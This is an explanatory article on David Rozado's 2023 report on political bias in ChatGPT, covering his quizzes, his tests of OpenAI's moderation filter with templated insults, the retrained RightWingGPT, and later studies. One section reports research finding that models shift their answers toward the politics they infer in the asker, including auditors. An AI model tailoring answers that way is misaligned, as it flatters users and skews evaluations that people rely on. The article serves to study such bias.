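# "Danger in the Machine": David Rozado's 2023 Manhattan Institute report on political and demographic bias in ChatGPT

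## The report, the systems it tested and its press coverage

David Rozado's *Danger in the Machine* is a 16-page issue brief about political and demographic bias in ChatGPT and other OpenAI software. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published it on 14 March 2023. Rozado was then an associate professor at Te Pūkenga, the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, and had studied bias in language software before ChatGPT existed. The brief cites a 2020 paper of his when it defines algorithmic bias as systematic, repeatable outputs that "unfairly discriminate against or privilege one group category over another".

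The brief reports three experiments. Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 of them rated its answers as left-leaning. He ran thousands of insulting sentences about different groups through OpenAI's moderation filter and found that it often marked an insult as hateful for one group but allowed the same words about another. He also retrained an OpenAI model to give right-leaning answers, for less than $300 in computing costs, and called it RightWingGPT. The brief ends with six conclusions and recommendations, including that AI systems should stay neutral on most questions of value.

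Readers who distrust a conservative publisher can check part of the report. Rozado posted the complete quiz transcripts online in January 2023 as *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests* (2023), and the brief links to a second public repository for the filter tests. RightWingGPT is harder to check because he never released it.

### The software behind the experiments

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI trained the early 2023 version in two main stages. It first trained the model on a very large body of text from the internet, from which the model learned grammar, facts and, presumably, some of the writers' opinions. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, OpenAI had people rank the quality of the model's replies and adjusted the model to produce more replies like those they ranked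 highly.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it passed a million users in five days. The company kept updating it, so any finding from that winter applies to a particular version. Most of the brief's quiz results come from the 9 January 2023 version.

The moderation filter is a separate program, also from OpenAI's GPT family of models. It scores text written by a user or a model for hate, threats, encouragement of self-harm and sexual content. If a score passes a threshold, the filter flags the text but takes no other action. An application that uses the filter can then block the text, warn the user or close the user's account.

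Fine-tuning, the technique behind RightWingGPT, means training an existing model further on a small set of examples to change how it answers. Developers usually use it to adapt a general model to a narrow job, such as medical diagnosis, at a fraction of the cost of building the original.

### Where the bias might come from

The brief offers three possible sources for ChatGPT's leftward lean, and Rozado tested none of them.

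Rozado first suggests that the bias may come from the training text. He reasons that influential Western institutions such as newspapers, universities and social media platforms probably supply a large share of that text, and that most professionals in them lean left, so their politics may influence the text and, through it, the model. As evidence that they lean left, he cites surveys of journalists and academics and news reports on the political donations of Twitter's employees. The donations are weak support for his explanation, since Twitter's users, not its employees, wrote the posts that a model might have learned from.

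The bias may also have come from the people who ranked ChatGPT's replies. They may have favoured answers they agreed with, or OpenAI may have given them slanted instructions. The designers of ChatGPT and its filters may have introduced bias through their own decisions, on purpose or by accident.

Rozado had been more definite about the cause of ChatGPT's bias a few months earlier. In his first post on the subject, which UnHerd (2022) quoted, he wrote that the "most likely explanation" was that ChatGPT's training text overrepresented "establishment sources of information". The brief no longer ranks the possible explanations, and its last recommendation is to research which is right. RightWingGPT shows that a modest amount of later training can change a model's politics considerably. This makes it plausible that human raters shifted ChatGPT's politics, but it is not evidence that they did.

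A later study by other researchers, *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* (2024), compared the output of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two generations of OpenAI's models, in languages that are each spoken mostly in one country. On abortion, the Swedish output was significantly more liberal than the Polish output, in line with known attitudes in the two countries. This difference points to the training text as the source, because the developer was the same for both languages but the text was not. The study also found that OpenAI's later corrections to GPT-4 added a further bias without removing the underlying one.

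*How Chatbots became Political*, a March 2024 New York Times essay, described a later study by Rozado in which the leftward lean appeared after fine-tuning. Together, the two studies are consistent with his original suspicion that internet text contributes to the lean, but they make it unlikely that internet text is the only cause.

### From newsletter to issue brief

Very little in the brief was new. Rozado had already published all three experiments over the preceding months, mostly in his Substack newsletter.

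Rozado published the first post on 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. It covered a handful of quizzes, one of which placed ChatGPT among "establishment liberals". He also wrote about four of the quizzes for the libertarian magazine Reason, in *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*. Commentators quickly picked up the results. Rob Lownie of UnHerd, a British opinion site, accepted the left-liberal reading and asked the chatbot some questions himself. He noticed that it answered "Strongly disagree" to a statement about free markets where Rozado had got "Disagree". The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), relayed the findings but put more emphasis on the chatbot being "pro-Western".

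Rozado then changed his mind twice. He repeated the quizzes in late December and reported that the answers had "gravitated towards the center in three out of the four tests", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*. He inferred that OpenAI was steering ChatGPT to the middle, and he approved. Campus Reform, a conservative site that covers American universities, then ran a cautious article headlined *Research inconclusive on whether new chatbot is biased against conservatives*. In January he gave the newer version of ChatGPT the full set of 15 quizzes, and 14 rated its answers as left-leaning. He described his December findings as preliminary and based on limited data. He deserves credit for correcting himself in public, but the episode suggests that a few quizzes, taken by hand, can establish only so much about a product that keeps changing. The size of the December shift is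 also unsettled, because Rozado's later journal article reports it in two of the four tests rather than three.

The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire, reported the filter results in February under the headline *Popular AI Less Likely To Flag ‘Hateful Content’ That Targets Whites, Republicans, Men*. By then the complaint that ChatGPT was "woke" had spread well beyond Rozado's readers. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), a news article of 10 February, described the chatbot refusing to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" while praising Joe Biden. It also quoted Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left, calling the matter "a serious concern". Rozado announced the retrained model, RightWingGPT, the same month. He wrote that he had chosen the name "half-jokingly", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023).

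On 2 March the journal Social Sciences published his article *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), which reports the same 15 quizzes and proposes the same sources of bias. It is more careful than the brief, with a paragraph on the weaknesses of political quizzes that the brief lacks. It also proposes three remedies for the bias. OpenAI could change its team of raters to represent a wide range of views, people from across the political spectrum could vet the raters' instructions, and a filter could detect questions of value in users' prompts and steer the chatbot towards more balanced replies. The first two remedies would help only if the raters were part of the problem, which Rozado had not shown.

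The brief followed twelve days later and presented the quizzes, the filter and RightWingGPT together for general readers. In the accompanying press release, *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023), the Manhattan Institute added that the Biden administration's equity efforts could further embed such biases in the AI systems of federal agencies, including the Department of Defense. Rozado does not make this political point in the brief. He later wrote a second report for the institute, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025).

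### What the press made of it

The New York Post and Breitbart covered the brief on the day it came out. The most striking headline about the filter experiment came from TechStory, a technology site that retold the Post's article: "ChatGPT allows hate speech against GOP" (the Republican Party). Further down, the article quoted Rozado's sentence about OpenAI's content moderation system, then referred to ChatGPT again.

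Rozado's experiment does not support that headline. He generated the insults himself from sentence templates and sent them to the filter, which returned scores. He did not test whether ChatGPT would write such an insult, or how it would reply to a user who typed one. Those depend on the chatbot's own training and on what the application does with a flag. A product that blocks whatever the filter flags will let more through where the filter is lenient, but readers would have taken the headline as a claim about what a chatbot will say, not about what a product screens out.

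Journalists had some excuse for confusing ChatGPT with OpenAI's moderation system. The Manhattan Institute's press release attributes to ChatGPT the "flagging [of] negative comments as hateful for some but not others". A caption in the brief says "ChatGPT/OpenAI" classified an insult about women, as though the product and the company were one system. The Daily Caller News Foundation's February story correctly referred to an automated moderation system, but a paragraph later said Rozado fed his prompts "to ChatGPT". Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT* also described ChatGPT as more permissive of negative comments about conservatives.

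The New York Times article of 22 March, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*, opened with the quizzes and moved quickly to RightWingGPT, the model Rozado had retrained. He let the newspaper try it, and at times it gave reporters misinformation. The Times presented AI as "another front in the political and cultural wars" and reported Rozado's warning that partisan chatbots could become "information bubbles on steroids". Wired wrote about RightWingGPT in April. The conservative press mostly covered Rozado's argument that OpenAI's products leaned left, while the Times focused on his argument that anyone with a few hundred dollars could make a chatbot lean whichever way they liked.

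Rozado also made the second argument in interviews with conservative outlets. In Shelby Kearns's interview for Campus Reform, *Q+A: Research scientist explains the need for politically-neutral AI*, he presented RightWingGPT as an illustration "that politically aligned AI systems are dangerous". The Carolina Journal's video interview about the brief, *Exposing political and ideological bias in ChatGPT*, began with the left-of-centre bias. Most of the Fox News article was about a plan by Rozado and Steve McIntosh, who runs a think tank called the Institute for Cultural Evolution, to offer right-leaning, left-leaning and "depolarizing" answers side by side.

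OpenAI seems never to have responded publicly to the report. Neither OpenAI nor Rozado answered the Daily Caller News Foundation's request for comment on the filter results. Fox News cited only general statements from OpenAI, in which the company warned that more capable models might do more to "reinforce entire ideologies" and promised in February to explore models whose values users could define.

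In *Hijacking algorithmic bias*, Cohen and Toch (2026) examined the wider argument that the brief had joined. They studied posts on X (formerly Twitter) from February to June 2023 in which people shared their own informal experiments with ChatGPT. They found that conservative users had taken over the idea of algorithmic bias, which had grown out of liberal concerns about fairness, and used it to advance their own politics. Cohen and Toch call this "discourse hijacking". Some posts were mocking or playful, and some were part of coordinated action. A summary on Toch's university website, *New paper in Information, Communication & Society*, adds that many of the viral posts drew on the older liberal critique and that academics had often written these posts.

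Cohen and Toch's abstract does not mention Rozado, and a think-tank brief with public data differs from a mocking post on X, but their main distinction fits his work. On their account, liberal critics treat bias as a matter of power and object when an algorithm adds to the disadvantages of people who already have little. Conservative critics often leave power out and look for bias against dominant groups. Rozado's definition also leaves out power. He counts a filter as biased if it treats an insult about men more leniently than the same insult about women, whatever the standing of men and women in society. In the brief, he calls such differences "a slippery slope" that in most cases runs against the values of liberal democracies. Someone who defines bias in terms of power could accept all his filter scores and still deny that they show unfairness.

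## Fifteen political quizzes given to ChatGPT

Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 online political orientation tests, which place the test-taker on a political scale or match them with a party or ideology. He typed every question into ChatGPT, entered its replies in the test, and recorded the result.

Fourteen of the fifteen quizzes rated ChatGPT as left-leaning, and the Nolan Test rated it as moderate. The Political Compass Test put it in the left-libertarian quadrant, meaning left on economics and libertarian rather than authoritarian on social questions. The World's Smallest Political Quiz rated it "progressive", the Pew Political Typology Quiz "establishment liberal" and the 2006 Political Ideology Selector "very liberal". The iSideWith quiz matched it with the Democratic, Green and Socialist parties, among others. Rozado writes that repeating the tests gave similar results, but he does not say how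 many times he repeated them.

ChatGPT's answers were against the death penalty and in favor of abortion, a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy. They also included the claims that corporations exploit developing countries, that people who refuse to work should still get unemployment benefits, and that white people benefit from privilege. Rozado also lists some less obviously political answers, such as that abstract art is valuable and that people can be moral without religion.

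The evidence is a little narrower than the figure of 14 out of 15 suggests. According to an endnote, the 9 January version of ChatGPT refused some of the Pew quiz's questions, so Rozado used a result from the 15 December version, which had answered them all. The January version completed the other 14 tests and scored as left-leaning on 13 of them. Two of those were the same quiz in English and Spanish. Six of the 15 tests came from a single website, IDRlabs, according to the reference list of the journal version, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*.

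When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it mostly replied that it had none. It occasionally said that its training text might contain bias, but more often it claimed to give neutral, factual information. Rozado accepts that a chatbot should state what the evidence settles, for example that vaccines do not cause autism. But he thinks it should not claim to be neutral while taking sides on questions that evidence cannot settle, such as whether abortion or the death penalty is desirable.

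### Whether a quiz can measure a chatbot's politics

People who take a political quiz usually have opinions already, and would give much the same answers if the wording changed a little. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is true of language models. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

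They found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of them, including Rozado's, used forced choice, which means telling the model to pick one of the fixed answers. According to their entry on his journal article, whose results the brief reuses, he added "Please choose one of the following" to his prompts and did not test whether other wordings changed the result. He leaves this instruction out when he describes his method in the brief. They also question some of the quizzes, pointing out that IDRlabs offers its Political Coordinates Test alongside one that tells people which Greek god they resemble.

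Röttger and colleagues gave 10 models the test's propositions and four answers without telling them to choose one. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked an answer, and the fourth did so once. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that did not pick an answer, drawn evenly from all 10 models. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It argued both sides in 63 and one side in 22. These models were newer than the ones Rozado tested, and the early ChatGPT may have given opinions more readily. Still, if Rozado had not required a choice, ChatGPT might have answered many quiz questions with something close to the denials he objected to.

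GPT-3.5's scores also depended on how the question was worded. The researchers forced it to choose an answer and put the question in ten nearly identical ways. The test's economic and social axes both run from −10 to 10, with negative numbers meaning left on the first and libertarian on the second. When told to "state" its opinion, GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 on economics and −4.4 on the social axis. When asked how it "perceives" each proposition, it scored −1.5 and −1.9. That gap is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. But it scored in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

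The answers changed again when they asked for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing, and it never switched the other way. Two-thirds of the changes on economic questions moved it to the right, and 85% of those on social questions made it more libertarian. The quizzes' "left-libertarian" verdict may therefore exaggerate how far left ChatGPT is on economics. An earlier study in their review supports this. Shangbin Feng and colleagues let models reply freely and then classified the replies. Feng's team put an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT at about 0 on economics and −4 on the social axis, while the forced-choice studies of GPT-3.5 models had mostly put them between −3 and −7 on economics.

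The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar objection in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* to a different study, which Fabio Motoki, Valdemar Pinho Neto and Victor Rodrigues published in August 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor asked the same 62 questions without forcing a choice, and GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 and GPT-3.5 on 33. When told to pick an option, both models gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. They argue that the forced answers matter little in practice because people do not use chatbots this way. This argument applies equally to Rozado's quizzes, but their complaint that Motoki and colleagues tested an older model instead of ChatGPT does not, because Rozado used ChatGPT itself.

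In April 2023, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, checked ChatGPT for consistency. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes how they gave it pairs of opposite statements, each in a new chat, and told it to consider only facts and reply "Support" or "Not support". On several issues, the two replies were consistent with each other and left-leaning. For instance, ChatGPT supported the statement that single-payer healthcare would benefit society and rejected the statement that it would not. It also consistently favored higher taxes on people with high incomes and a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons.

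On other issues, ChatGPT rejected both of two opposing statements. GPT-4 answered "Not support" to the statement that using the SAT, a standardised test, for college admissions is racially discriminatory, and to the statement that it is not. GPT-3.5 supported the first statement and rejected the second. Both versions rejected the statements that a universal basic income would be good policy and that it would be bad policy. Brookings calls such pairs of answers inconsistent, which seems a little harsh for basic income, since a model told to go by facts alone could reasonably answer that the facts support neither statement. But if a quiz includes only one statement from such a pair, a model that rejects both will score as left-wing or right-wing depending on which one the quiz includes.

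Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte had already found something similar in January 2023. According to Röttger and colleagues, when they negated the propositions of the Political Compass Test, ChatGPT stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but scored much closer to the centre.

### Why the lean is probably real

Unstable answers alone would not produce Rozado's results. ChatGPT scored left of centre on quizzes with different questions and scoring rules, and did so again when he repeated them. Rozado later ran randomly chosen answers through a set of quizzes in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), and they scored close to the centre.

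Other researchers got similar results with different methods. Hartmann and colleagues mainly used German and Dutch voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. *POW* (2025) summarises their finding as a match with the Green parties of both countries. Brookings wrote its own statements to test ChatGPT and concluded that many of the responses had a clear left-leaning bias.

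Motoki and colleagues found a bias towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain, and checked the result by shuffling the order of the questions 100 times. Their study is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The prompt also asked the model how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer, and AI Snake Oil reports that when Colin Fraser swapped the order of those two requests, the model's own "opinions" agreed with Republicans most of the time.

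Together, the early studies support Rozado's finding that ChatGPT leaned left much better than they support any particular estimate of how far. They are also better evidence of what ChatGPT answered when pressed than of what its users normally read.

### Rozado's later studies

Rozado's 2024 study addressed some of these criticisms. He gave 11 quizzes to 24 chat models from many developers, ten times each, for a total of 2,640. His software put each question in a fresh conversation and added a randomly chosen introduction and closing instruction, so that the result wouldn't depend on a single wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo then matched each reply to one of the quiz's answers. The models leaned left on most of the quizzes, and on the Political Compass Test they averaged −3.7 on economics and −4.2 on the social axis. The Nolan Test again rated most of them as centrist. Rozado calls that test an outlier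 and says its disagreement with the others warrants further study of whether such quizzes are valid.

He also tested five base models, which have had only the first stage of training. They scored near the centre, but Rozado rightly treats this as inconclusive evidence that the lean comes from later training. The base models gave no usable answer 42% of the time, and when he checked a sample of the automatic matches by hand, he agreed with only 56% of them. The scores were barely distinguishable from those of random answers, so the models could have picked up a lean from their training text without the quizzes detecting it.

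Rozado rejects the comparison of quizzes to a spinning arrow because his results consistently leaned the same way. A model's score on a quiz typically varied by about 8% between runs. This is a fair reply to the criticism that the results are random, but not to the criticism that quizzes force a model to choose an answer, which he accepts is "more valid". A third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly because it said it had no political preferences. His software then asked the question again, up to ten times.

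By January 2025 Rozado no longer relied on quizzes alone. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which the Manhattan Institute published that month, he concedes that quizzes have "calibration biases" of their own and that forced answers do not reflect how people normally use chatbots. He combined three quizzes into one measure, added three measures based on free text, and applied all four to 20 chat models.

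One of the new measures compares a model's vocabulary with American politicians'. Rozado took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used much more than Republicans in remarks made in Congress between 2010 and 2022, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favoured, such as "balanced budget". He had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then calculated how far each model's use of the phrases was from each party's. The score is the distance from the Democrats minus the distance from the Republicans, so a negative score means a model writes more like a Democrat. All 20 models had negative scores. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million news articles from 48 outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of the outlets' bias.

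For the other two, he had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the same texts. It labelled the policy recommendations, 30 from each model on each of 27 topics, as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rated the tone of the comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists. All 20 models' recommendations leaned left, and the comments were on average more positive about left-of-centre figures.

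Rozado put the four measures on a common scale and averaged them. The least biased model was Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B, followed by xAI's Grok, Mistral 7B, Meta's Llama 2 7B, Zephyr 7B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even these leaned moderately left. Google also made the two most biased models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The next most biased were Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family behind the original ChatGPT, was the tenth least biased. Rozado admits that a different mix of methods might give a different ranking.

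The free-text measures are much better evidence than the quizzes alone, but they also have problems. GPT-4o mini did the judging for two of them, and it may misplace the political centre, since Rozado ranks the larger GPT-4o among the most biased models. A warmer tone towards some politicians could reflect what those politicians did. On the vocabulary measure, a model that Rozado had deliberately trained to lean right used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, which suggests that neutral prose might score as Democratic. Rozado acknowledges that phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English.

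### The lean in recent models

Most recent models still lean moderately left. The best evidence of how far they lean comes from Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test, the Pew typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. All six leaned left on all three. The survey questions are the most informative because the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to the Democrats on 57–63% of the questions, where an even split would be 50%, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

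Törnberg and Schimmel then added a few words to the prompt in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. They also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. Even when the prompt gave no hint of who was asking, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time.

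Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking, typically a researcher or pollster. The models' own reports are weak evidence for that explanation, as the researchers acknowledge, but the swing in their answers is very large. If the early ChatGPT behaved the same way, the quiz format produced some of the lean that Rozado recorded, and the lean would have been smaller for a plainly conservative user.

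*PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play conversations instead of quizzes. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, but its scores varied so much that the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

Grok is hard to place in other tests too. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports testing seven chatbots with the wording from Rozado's 2024 study. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, yet the Pew quiz rated it an "establishment liberal", the same label ChatGPT received in December 2022. The other mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered, but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused, so a quiz is of little use for comparing them with the rest.

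Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 American users, who asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions just before the November 2026 midterms. With ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on, its answers moved towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, far less than the swing Törnberg and Schimmel produced by stating the user's politics outright. ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. The project measured the effect of memory, not ChatGPT's overall lean, so a tilt common to all the answers would not show up in these figures.

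## Insults about different groups run through OpenAI's moderation filter

The filter experiment avoids the main problem with the quizzes, because a classifier scores any text it receives and Rozado did not have to force an answer. He also controlled the wording much more tightly. He took 356 adjectives for bad traits and behaviour from his 2020 paper and put each one into 19 sentence templates. That gave him 6,764 insults, which he could aim at any group by changing only its name. He did this for 78 group names, producing more than half a million sentences. Rozado reports similar results with other templates and with lists of between 26 and 820 adjectives.

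The filter gave each sentence a hate score from 0 to 1. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, defines a category's score as the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. Rozado averaged the scores for each group and compared the averages.

Insults about women scored much higher than the same insults about men. Insults about liberals scored higher than those about conservatives, and insults about Democrats higher than those about Republicans. Rozado measured the differences between groups with eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in scores that is explained by the group being insulted. It was 0.078 for women and men, 0.066 for eight ideological labels and 0.024 for four party labels.

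Whether a sentence was about women or men accounts for about 8% of the variation in those scores. Everything else, including how nasty the adjective was, accounts for the rest. That 8% puts the averages for women and men nearly 0.6 standard deviations apart, which social scientists would usually call a medium-sized effect. The party gap is much smaller. The two figures for political labels include every difference among the labels, including any between "Leftists" and "Left-wingers", so they do not measure the gap between left and right alone.

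### The ranking of 78 groups

Rozado ranked all the groups in one chart by average hate score. Disabled people came first, followed by "Blacks" and gay people. Republicans came second from last, and wealthy people came last. The table shows where some natural pairs of groups ranked.

| Group | Position (of 78) | Counterpart | Position (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 1 | Non-disabled | 23 |
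| Blacks | 2 | Whites | 25 |
| Gay people | 3 | Straight people | 27 |
| Muslims | 10 | Christians | 37 |
| Fat people | 15 | Thin people | 38 |
| Women | 21 | Men | 51 |
| Uneducated people | 53 | Educated people | 68 |
| Poor people | 56 | Rich people | 64 |
| Liberals | 58 | Conservatives | 66 |
| Democrats | 72 | Republicans | 77 |

Rozado concludes that the filter is "often—but not always" stricter about insults to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. The paired comparisons support this, but he acknowledges that the filter gave little protection to elderly people, poor people and people with little education, though most people consider them vulnerable. He also notes that it was stricter about insults to Democrats than to Republicans, although few people think of Democrats as disadvantaged.

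Other parts of the chart fit his explanation badly. "Whites" ranked one place above "Native americans". "Blacks" came 2nd, but "African americans" came 19th. "Arabs" were 13th and "Middle easterns" 33rd, though the filter may not have recognised such an odd label. "Asians" were 5th, but "Chinese" and "Japanese" were 34th and 36th. A filter that tracked how vulnerable a group seems should give similar scores to two names for much the same people, so these gaps suggest that it was also reacting to particular words.

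The same is true of the political labels. The left-wing label scored higher in all four matched pairs, but "Right-wing people" ranked above "Leftists", and "Conservatives" above "Democrats". Rozado described this part of the chart well in his original newsletter post, quoted in The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 30, 2023* (2023), where he wrote that the filter was more likely to allow insults about people on the left and the right, "but particularly right-leaning".

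### Scores, flags and p-values

The captions on Rozado's charts describe the "likelihood" that the filter will flag an insult as hateful, but the charts plot average scores, which can differ greatly from that likelihood. Suppose the filter flags any insult that scores above 0.5. It would flag every insult about one group if they all scored 0.55 and none about another if they all scored 0.45, although the averages are only 0.1 apart. It might also flag every insult about two groups with averages of 0.7 and 0.9. Rozado reports that the filter's verdicts often differed between groups, but he gives no rates.

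The brief's p-values are extremely small, in large part because Rozado tested so many sentences. For women and men, the p-value is about 10⁻²³⁹, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the filter treated the two alike. With 20 sentences per group and the same effect size (η² = 0.078), it would be about 0.08, which most researchers would not call statistically significant. The calculation also treats the sentences as independent, even though Rozado built them all from the same adjectives and templates.

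A better test would have compared each sentence about women with the matching sentence about men. This would have removed the variation between mild and severe insults, which the brief's method leaves in, and would probably have made the gap look more consistent. The gap between women and men is too large to be a statistical accident, but the p-values give very little indication of how much it matters.

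### What OpenAI meant the filter to catch

OpenAI released this version of the filter in August 2022 and announced it in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). Its definition of hate at the time, given in *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), covers hate based on race, ethnicity, caste, nationality, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The definition does not mention political party, ideology, wealth, age, education or body weight.

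This explains much of the bottom of the ranking. A filter that follows the definition should give low hate scores to insults about both Republicans and Democrats, wealthy and poor people, and university graduates and high school dropouts. Insults about political groups also had no other category, because OpenAI had defined one for harassment but had not yet made it available to developers.

The definition covers gender without distinguishing between women and men, so it does not explain the gap between them. It also does not explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because it covers neither group. The filter's rankings did not closely match the definition in other cases either. Fat people ranked above women although the definition leaves out weight, and Jehovah's Witnesses and evangelicals ranked in the bottom third although it includes religion.

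The way OpenAI trained the filter may help explain these differences. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe a problem they call counterfactual bias, in which a score changes when only the group named in the text changes. An earlier version of their filter confidently classified the phrase "black women." as hateful. Another classified "I hate black cats!" as hate. They suspected that the filter had learned to associate certain words with hate because they often appeared in hateful training examples.

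To correct this, they wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded" and filled in the subject. They labelled the sentence hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object, such as a "black blanket". They wanted to teach the filter that a group's name and a negative word might be hateful together, but that neither is hateful alone. They added 69,000 of these artificial examples, and the filter's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

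Rozado's test sentences have much the same form as these training examples, so his ranking may partly reflect which groups OpenAI put into its templates and what it called them. If the list included "Blacks" and "Asians" but not "African americans" or "Japanese", the filter could have learned to react more strongly to the first two. This is an inference, because the paper does not include the list. The other likely influence is ordinary internet text, where people insult some groups far more often than others.

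Markov and colleagues concede that they "could not fully eliminate" the bias. They worried mainly that the filter would flag harmless text about minorities who are frequent targets of hate. For example, the word "gay" may raise a hate score. Rozado found the same bias in the other direction, with the filter giving low scores to insults about groups that are targeted less.

Writing in UnHerd in December 2022, the software engineer Brian Chau had criticised the same template sentences. He found no overt partisans among the paper's authors and blamed discrimination law for the filter's categories. This plausibly explains why OpenAI protected some traits and not others, but it cannot explain the gap between women and men, because American discrimination law protects both.

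### Whether a filter should treat all groups alike

Some people would defend a filter that is stricter about insults to women than to men. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) defines hate speech as an act of discrimination that helps to deny its targets equal opportunities and rights. On this view, whether a sentence is hateful depends partly on whom it targets. An insult can do more harm to people who already face exclusion or violence, and scoring the same words equally for everyone would ignore that difference.

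Rozado's "slippery slope" objection covers traits people cannot change, such as sex and ethnicity, and traits they only partly choose, such as religion and politics. He does not argue the point at length. His chart would have given him a stronger argument. If a filter weighs insults by the target's vulnerability, someone has to decide how vulnerable each group is, and hardly anyone would defend ranking Native Americans as less vulnerable than white people.

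Rozado set out the disagreement more fully in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), where he distinguishes individual fairness, which means treating people the same whatever their group, from group fairness, which may mean treating them differently to get more equal outcomes. He notes that some fairness goals are mathematically incompatible. If posts that mention one group are hateful more often than posts that mention another, an imperfect filter cannot have both the same rate of false alarms and the same share of correct flags for the two groups.

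OpenAI could not easily defend its filter by arguing that vulnerable groups need more protection. Its published definition applies equally to women and men, and its researchers described differences between groups as a bias to be reduced, so the gap between women and men was a fault by the company's own standard. The argument also would not justify the gap between the parties, because Democrats are not a vulnerable group.

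A high score can hurt the group concerned as well as help it. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. The services wrongly flagged replies to hate speech, reclaimed slurs, and other content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed a lot of hate speech in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

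*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) also found that five services, including OpenAI's, were more likely to suppress speech related to identity than other speech. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, reported potential gaps in fairness in four services, including OpenAI's. A filter that is strict about insults to Black people may thus also block more of what Black people write about themselves. Rozado's experiment could not detect this effect because he tested only insults.

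### OpenAI's newer filter

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiment on the same software, because OpenAI withdrew its older text-moderation models in October 2025. It offers developers a newer filter, released in September 2024. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the same protected traits as before. It adds that hateful content about other groups, "e.g., chess players", counts as harassment, so an insult about Republicans now falls into a category. The document says the filter may still have counterfactual bias and describes the same template sentences as the remedy. It gives no scores for individual groups.

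The best evidence on the newer filter comes from Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. Their design resembles Rozado's on a larger scale. They combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, such as "are a plague on society", and added a call for hostility or violence to most sentences. This produced 7,668 hateful sentences per group. Including positive and neutral sentences for comparison, they had more than 1.3 million sentences.

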